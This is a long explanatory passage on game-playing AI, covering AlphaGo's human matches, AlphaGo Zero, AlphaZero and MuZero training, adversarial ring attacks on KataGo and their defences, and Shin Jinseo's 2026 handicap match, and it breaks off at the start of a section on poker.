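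AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Even when its opponent started with four stones on the board, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version running on many machines won every game against the other programs and 77% of games against single-machine AlphaGo. AlphaGo was clearly by far the strongest Go program, but only games against people could show how it compared with professionals.

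### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui had won the previous three European championships and was ranked 2 dan on the professional scale, which goes up to 9. He played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result secret until its paper appeared in January 2016. Fan and AlphaGo played two games a day, one formal and one informal, with an impartial referee. In the formal games each player had an hour and then three 30-second overtime periods. A player in overtime must make each move within 30 seconds or lose a period. The informal games had only the overtime periods.

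Fan chose the conditions beforehand, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games.

If the players had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won all five formal games only about 3% of the time. The match is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan, but weak evidence of how it compared with the world's best players, because Fan was then ranked about 630th. Silver and colleagues still wrote that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players", which nothing in the paper established. The team had tied its rating scale to Fan's rating of 2908, and the ten games against him were the only link between the programs' ratings and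 those of people.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, a South Korean 9-dan professional with 18 world titles and one of the best players in the game's history. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected an easy win and thought of the match as a casual experiment.

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul for a million-dollar prize. Each player had two hours a game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, and neither had a head start (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Every game ended when one side resigned.

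| Game | Date | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

Lee did not find a weakness in AlphaGo until the fourth game. When a reporter asked him about its weaknesses after the second, he replied, "Obviously I haven't managed to find them out," according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

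### Move 37

The most famous move of the match was the 37th of game two, counting both players' moves. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the right side of the board, pressing it towards the edge from above. This move, called a shoulder hit, is common against a stone on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, where a shoulder hit traditionally seemed too generous because it lets the opponent take more territory along the side.

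AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, nearly all of whom said no human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond. He later said he had thought AlphaGo relied on calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this figure, the *P* in the search formula, came from the policy network trained on human games. It is therefore an estimate of how often strong players on an online server would choose the move, not a count of how often professionals had played it in similar positions.

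The formula also shows how AlphaGo could reach a move with such a low probability. The version that played Lee had improved since the paper, but the published constants are good enough for an illustration. Suppose the search has run 100,000 simulations in a fairly even position. The leading move has *P* = 0.5, has had 80,000 tries and averages 0.10, so its total is about 0.11. An untried move with *P* = 0.0001 starts with *Q* = 0 and a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16, so the search tries it. The bonus halves after one try, and after that the move needs good results to get more tries.

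Move 37 shows that training on human games did not confine AlphaGo to human moves. Its search and value network could lead it to play a move that the policy network had given a low probability. It is less clear whether the move won the game, because one win cannot show how much a single early move contributed. The British Go Association called it the turning point in its report, but professional player An Younggil praised Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

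Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes the move as a signal that AI was ready to start on real scientific problems. The move supports only the narrower claim that AI could find good moves that experts had learned to dismiss, in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, where a program can test moves in millions of simulated games.

### Lee's win in game four

In game four Lee took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build strength in the centre, then invaded it. Commentators thought the plan was failing. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee won. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, called the move "really brilliant". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

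DeepMind's researchers spent the next day looking for a bug and found none (IT Brew, 2025). The Go writer David Ormerod suggested that the cause was a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo uses its policy network to predict its opponent's moves as well as to suggest its own, so it spends little search time on replies that people would rarely play. If the point of such a reply appears only many moves later, its first results may look poor and the search will turn to other moves.

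This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. AlphaGo no longer had to predict move 78 once Lee had played it, yet it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it made its next move. That estimate did not collapse until move 87, so AlphaGo must also have misjudged the position for several turns.

AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves, which Ormerod considered typical of Monte Carlo programs. A likely explanation is that AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, with no reward for losing by less. When every sensible line seems to lose, such a program may choose a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it, which a professional will not do.

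Game four showed that a top player could find a serious weakness in AlphaGo within a few games. Song Taegon, another professional, said after the game that Lee was learning to read AlphaGo better. Redmond thought AlphaGo made a mistake at move 48 of game five similar to the one in game four, and the program had to come from behind to win.

The 4–1 score is also only weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's true winning rate runs from about 28% to 99%. AlphaGo was probably stronger than Lee in March 2016, but the match alone could not show that it was reliably stronger.

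### Ke Jie, May 2017

Much stronger evidence came between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, when a new version of AlphaGo called Master played professionals in fast online games and won 60 in a row. If those games were a fair sample, its true winning rate against such opponents at that speed was at least 94%. But fast games give people little time to think, so DeepMind still needed to test AlphaGo in slower ones.

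Master played that test against 19-year-old Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Ke had led one widely used world ranking since late 2014. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how, early in the first game, Ke played deep in a corner, a move that AlphaGo often played but people rarely did. AlphaGo won that game by half a point and the other two when Ke resigned, after 155 and 209 moves.

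Ke's half-point loss, the smallest possible, does not mean that he nearly won, because AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by 50. The program would give up points to make a win more certain, so a small lead late in a game could mean that its win was safe. One of its creators explained during the Lee match that AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

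After the first game, Ke told reporters that AlphaGo had become a "completely different player" since the previous year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. He said that it used to have weaknesses, but that its understanding of the game now seemed beyond people.

AlphaGo would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all three games against an equal opponent, so the Ke match proves little by itself. Together with the 60 online wins, it is strong evidence that by May 2017 AlphaGo was superhuman, meaning reliably stronger than the best players in games without a head start. The evidence is weaker on whether it had flaws that people could learn to exploit. Lee found one in the earlier version within four games, while Ke played only three against Master. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after the match (Fortune, 2017), and no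 professional got a longer series in which to look for another flaw.

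## Go without human games: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves, then improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games in training. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

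### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

Along with the human games, DeepMind removed AlphaGo's hand-made features, such as whether a ladder would work. The new network received only the current board position, the positions from the previous seven turns, and whose turn it was. It needed the history because Go's rules forbid repeating an earlier position. DeepMind also dropped rollouts, so AlphaGo Zero used only its network to evaluate unfinished positions.

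A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. For any position, it gives a probability for every move, *p*, and estimates the result, *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaGo Zero kept AlphaGo's tree search, with nearly the same formula for choosing which moves to examine. It was also still given the rules of Go, which the search needs to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. It therefore had a perfect simulator of the game from the start.

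Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, used the new network design and training method, but its training started from human games and it kept the old features and rollouts.

### The training loop

A search usually finds much better moves than the network that guides it, because it checks the network's suggestions against the opponent's replies. AlphaGo Zero's training uses these better moves to improve the network.

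1. The program plays a game against itself. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often the search tried each option. Those shares are the search probabilities, π. An option that the search tried 1,120 times gets 0.70.
2. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picks at random according to π, so that its games differ. After that it plays the move the search tried most.
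3. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its π and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to π and *v* comes closer to *z*, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over, and the next games come from a stronger search.

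An equally strong network would pass the 55% test only about 2% of the time, so the program rarely replaced its best network by luck.

At first the network's outputs are useless, and the only reliable information is the score of finished games. The network can learn from these scores to judge positions near the end of the game. This improves the search at slightly earlier positions, and the process repeats back towards the opening.

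In the original AlphaGo's self-play training, a loss counted against all of the loser's moves, including the good ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the result directly trains only the estimate *v*. The network learns its move probabilities from the search, which compares the options in each position, so a good move in a lost game can still become more probable.

### The loss, with an example

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, called the loss, which it then tries to reduce. For each position AlphaGo Zero's loss is

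*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the player to move goes on to win. The table gives invented numbers for the network before and after some training.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (π and *z*) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Network before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Network after | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

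The squared error in predicting the result, (*z* − *v*)², falls from 0.8², or 0.64, to 0.6², or 0.36. One win does not raise *v* all the way to 1, because the training data also contains similar positions from lost games. If the player to move wins from 60% of these similar positions, the average squared error is smallest when *v* is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2.

−π·log *p* measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. For each move, the program multiplies the search probability by the natural logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the products and reverses the sign. Before training this gives

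−(0.25 × log 0.50 + 0.70 × log 0.30 + 0.05 × log 0.20) ≈ 1.10

and afterwards about 0.77. Most of the fall comes from move B, which the search liked and the network had underrated. The lowest possible value here is about 0.75, when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

In *c*‖θ‖², θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is 0.0001. If the squares add up to 1,000, the term adds 0.1 to the loss. This penalty discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

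### Three days and forty days

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it played that version in a 100-game match, with the same two-hour time limit as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, while its opponent used 48. It won all 100 games, which suggests a true winning rate of 96% or more against that version.

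The match does not show how much of the improvement came from giving up human games, because the network's design had also changed. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design by training old and new versions on the same self-play games. A newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

For a better comparison, the team took a second network of the same design and trained it instead to predict the moves in the KGS games that AlphaGo had learned from, then tested both networks on professional games.

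| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the result | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. With search added to both networks, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. This is strong evidence that self-play with search works better than copying people, but the human-trained network was not improved further through self-play, as AlphaGo's had been.

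Master was a tougher opponent because it had learned from human games and then from self-play. To play it, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a network twice as deep and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was stronger because human knowledge no longer limited it. The result shows that the program did not need human games, but not that those games had held Master back, because Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero in its input features and use of rollouts.

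DeepMind published no games between AlphaGo Zero and people, so the evidence that it was superhuman is indirect. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if Master could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time. Results between programs don't always carry over to games against people. But Master had won all 63 of its published games against professionals, so AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly stronger on average than anyone alive.

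After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it could tell which groups would live or die. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then played some new ones of its own in preference to them. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though they are one of the first things people learn.

### The network with and without search

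DeepMind also entered AlphaGo Zero's network on its own in a tournament. The network played the move with the highest probability, while the full programs had five seconds a move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 |
| Master | 4858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3055 |

The network alone came within 90 rating points of the full program that had beaten Fan Hui. It was far stronger than the original AlphaGo's policy network, which was rated 1517 without search.

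Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable over so large a gap. Search had added about 1,400 points to the original AlphaGo on a single machine, so a better network had not made search less useful.

The network's own strength also came partly from search, because it had learned its moves by imitating searches of 1,600 simulations each. It could then use some of what those searches had found without running a new one.

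### AlphaZero: the same method in chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind applied the method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes only a few changes. Both games allow draws, so *v* became an estimate of the average result, with a draw counting as 0. Go positions are equivalent when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also skipped the 55% test and always used its latest network.

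DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using almost the same settings. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many as they did in four hours.

Chess programs had been stronger than people for years, so Stockfish was a much harder test than a grandmaster. It used alpha-beta search, like Deep Blue and SHARP, and examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. Earlier chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network better because averaging tends to cancel out the network's errors.

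AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in the first match. It also played 1,200 games from twelve popular human openings, winning 290 and losing 24. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that in most of the games AlphaZero won, Stockfish evaluated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before the position collapsed.

### The dispute over Stockfish

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers that the match result was "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish normally chooses when to spend extra time on a move, but DeepMind had fixed the time at one minute a move. The version was a year old and ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, its memory of positions already examined, was far too small for that many searches. Romstad expected more draws under normal conditions. He also called the match a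 comparison of "apples to orangutans", because AlphaZero used custom chips that nobody could buy.

Another complaint was that Stockfish had no opening book, the list of prepared first moves that chess programs usually rely on. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (Klein, 2017) reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" for this reason but still thought AlphaZero would have won.

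DeepMind played a rematch in early 2018 and published it that December in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. They gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, its other settings also came from the championship final, and it had tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces. Stockfish could now manage its own time, while AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

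| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead implied by the score | 100 | 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead in Elo points fell by about half. AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, so the new conditions may not explain the whole difference. AlphaZero still won, and its 155 wins to 6 losses leave no real doubt that it was stronger under those conditions.

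Further matches addressed the other objections. AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish by nearly the same margin. It also beat a version with a strong opening book, although Pete (2018) notes in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind only with a thirtieth. This result best answers the complaint about hardware, because cutting a program's time to a tenth is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast.

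The four chips AlphaZero used were also less exotic than critics had thought. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compare the speed of each chip to that of a high-end graphics card, and ChessBase pointed out that a $1,200 card performed about as well.

DeepMind ran all these matches itself, and McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, noted that the newly released Stockfish 10 might have done better. But the method's credibility did not depend on DeepMind's tests, because volunteers had by then built Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which was competing against Stockfish in public tournaments.

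The shogi result was more one-sided, with AlphaZero winning 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, so the method had not needed to rotate and reflect the board.

### What "from scratch" leaves out

DeepMind described these programs as learning from scratch, which is accurate in the sense that they began with random weights and used no human games or advice about good play. AlphaGo Zero was even allowed to fill in its own safe points, a beginner's mistake that programmers had ruled out by hand in all previous Go programs.

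AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it started with the rules, a scoring method that works for any final position, and a network designed for a square grid. People had also designed the learning method and borrowed the network type from image recognition, and an automatic procedure had tuned the search in a preliminary run.

Learning "from scratch" still took a great deal of experience. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios, in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that AlphaGo Zero's roughly five million games were "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, and the program played more than 50 times that many in three days of training.

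DeepMind's next system, MuZero, searched without using the rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe a network with three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third estimates *p* and *v* from the internal state. MuZero can then search by using only this model to predict the results of sequences of actions. The model does not have to represent the board in a form a person could read.

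MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, where its search had no simulator to use. In Go, with ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, MuZero still did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules.

Extra search helped much less in the Atari games. MuZero gained little beyond about 100 simulations and played well with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned what search would otherwise add. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned some of this too, but search still improved its play in Go much more.

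MuZero still had to play the real games millions of times and receive each result from the game itself. Its method also did not directly apply to games of imperfect information such as poker.

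## How secure the lead over humans is in Go

People had few chances to look for weaknesses in AlphaGo, but anyone can run KataGo and play it as often as they like. David Wu, who also wrote SHARP, released it as open-source software in 2019. Two results against KataGo seem at first to conflict. By 2023 an AI researcher had learned to beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat it 2–1, but he received a two-stone head start.

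### How strong KataGo is

KataGo learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. Wu added an input that marks stones a ladder would capture, and also trained the network to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. These and other changes made its training far more efficient.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of KataGo's best network as of mid-2022. Without search, the network played like a weak professional. With more than about 128 simulations a move, it was stronger than any person. At 512 simulations, its estimated rating was 4500, compared with 3845 for the best human player, who would therefore win about one game in 45.

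These ratings are indirect. They start from ELF OpenGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues then used games between programs to place KataGo on the same scale. This assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C, but their own experiment produced an exception.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

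Wang and colleagues trained a new attacking network against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games, instead of using self-play. The network started out playing random moves against weak early versions of KataGo, and faced stronger versions as it began to win.

They also changed the search so that the attacker predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. It therefore looked for moves that would work against KataGo in particular, even if a good player would easily refute them. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

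The first attacker exploited the way a game ends. Both players pass when they have nothing left to gain, and people then agree which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules that KataGo used skip this step, so a few dead stones can stop a player's territory from counting. KataGo passed before capturing the attacker's dead stones, and the attacker then passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search. But the trick depends on an unusual rule, and its best version won only 8% of games once KataGo used 16 simulations a move.

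The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker against this version. The attacker found a much more serious flaw, and its attack also worked against the ordinary KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million simulations take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 simulations a move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

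### The rings that KataGo misjudges

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is usually easy. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

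The attacker is otherwise a very poor player. Wang and colleagues put it on the Go server KGS for a month, and even novices could beat it. The results are like rock-paper-scissors: amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an AI researcher and the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In other games, he beat KataGo when it used 100,000 simulations a move.

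Pelrine needed only game records to learn the attack, whereas the attacking program could practise endlessly against an opponent that never learned from its losses. One could call the program's advantage unfair, since a human champion who lost this way would probably not fall for it many times. The flaw is not peculiar to KataGo, because other people have since used ring attacks to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

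AlphaZero itself was probably vulnerable to a similar attack. Wang and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which an attacker won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations a move. They could not establish how strong the copy was, and their estimates range from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, which used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move.

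In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence on newer networks that had trained for longer, and tested two other defences. New attackers still beat KataGo with rings. One attacker also exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. This "gift" attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

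In each of the second defence's nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42% of its games against a KataGo using 65,536 simulations a move. The training also seems to have made KataGo weaker overall, since the original network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

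The third defence used a different type of network. AlphaGo and KataGo use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. For example, information travelling around a ring might make the network count the same empty point twice. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a ring attack also beat it.

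| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the transformer's simulations per move | Won by the attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of its target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Arms race | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
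| Arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the transformer took a lot of training. The attacker had trained for longer than its target, counting its earlier training against KataGo. The arms race also gave some protection, since the newly trained attacker won 81% of its games when its target ran 512 simulations a move but only 4% when the target ran 4,096.

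None of the defences met a fairly modest standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A Go program fails this standard if an ordinary competent player could reliably turn its losses into wins by taking over at well-chosen moments. Amateurs could do that in all of these attacks, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. A human expert also carried out several of the attacks by hand.

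### Shin Jinseo's match with a two-stone head start

Shin played KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. In every game he took Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts this head start at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), based on reports from the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts it at 18.5 points and gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game.

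| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo won when Shin resigned |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Some coverage missed the importance of the two stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves them out of its headline and calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had beaten it at least three years earlier without a head start.

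Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a weak source because it is an automatically generated news brief. These limits probably did not reduce KataGo to human strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that a few hundred simulations were enough to surpass the best players, and the speed they give for a powerful home computer would allow tens of thousands in 20 seconds.

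Shin had hoped to win all three games. In the first, KataGo played an unexpected early move and beat him badly, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He then decided to protect his lead by keeping the game simple, and in the second game he chose a long standard sequence of moves that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose.

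In the third game both sides mostly built territory, and Shin avoided a complicated fight. He attacked at move 80, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre and turned it into territory. According to 羊城晚报, when a program starts a fight or ignores a weak group, its opponent has to assume it has already found a good continuation. Avoiding fights therefore gives a person the best chance of keeping a head start.

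KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost, cutting Shin's lead by roughly 13 points in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures only roughly indicate who played better, because a player who is ahead can sensibly give up points for safety. But a top professional with a 17-point lead would almost never lose to an equal, whereas Shin lost one of the three games and feared losing another.

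IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap. But three games are too few to show whether he would usually win at that handicap, since his true winning rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

### What the results say about "superhuman"

The least demanding standard for superhuman play is a match win against a top player. AlphaGo had already met it in even games, and Shin's win from a large starting lead does not change that.

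His match is also good evidence, independent of ratings from games between programs, that KataGo is stronger on average than the best players. If the world's top player has a difficult game with a two-stone head start, he would probably lose nearly every game without one.

The strictest test is whether a program has no weakness that people can exploit. KataGo clearly failed it in 2022, as did every defended version that Tseng and colleagues tested, including the May 2024 network. Shin's match provides little evidence about later versions because he planned to hold on to his lead rather than set a trap.

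### Why a much stronger program can have a blind spot

A program's average strength depends mostly on how well it plays the positions that come up often. Suppose a program misjudges large rings of stones, but this mistake decides only one in 10,000 of its games against ordinary strong opponents. Correcting it would raise the program's rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point, too little for a normal test to detect. But an opponent who can create such a ring in nine games out of ten will win about 90% of the time.

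Self-play can fail to correct this kind of mistake because both sides share it. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the side that could capture it has little reason to try, and the side that owns it has little reason to defend it. The game then ends without the capture, and the result seems to confirm that the ring was safe. Search can correct the network only if it examines the capture, but the same network guides the search and may steer it toward other moves.

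In theory, idealised self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent could exploit. Real training covers only a tiny part of Go and stops long before reaching equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the ring problem because changing the type of network did not remove it, but they did not test this directly.

One suggestion is to train Go programs against many more kinds of attack. The main obstacle is that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a possible shortcut, MADRID, which looks for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker. Another suggestion is to replace self-play with training against a varied group of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, although people found weaknesses in AlphaStar too.

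## Two-player poker: how programs learned to handle hidden cards

KataGo was stronger than any person but still easy to exploit. In two-player poker, researchers mainly wanted programs that were hard to exploit, so they tried to get close to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average in this kind of game.

### The game and the win-rate unit

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and can combine them with five shared cards on the table. Players bet before any shared cards appear, then again after the first three, the fourth and the fifth. At each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. "Limit" hold'em has fixed bet sizes, while in "no-limit" a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. "Heads-up" means only two players take part.

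Before each hand, one player must bet an amount called the big blind and the other must bet half as much. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who always folds loses 1,000 and 500 mbb on alternate hands, an average of 750. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable win rate, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

Luck easily hides an edge of that size. In limit hold'em, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so an edge of 50 mbb exceeds the 95% margin of error only after nearly 40,000 hands. No-limit results vary even more.

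### Why bluffing has to be unpredictable

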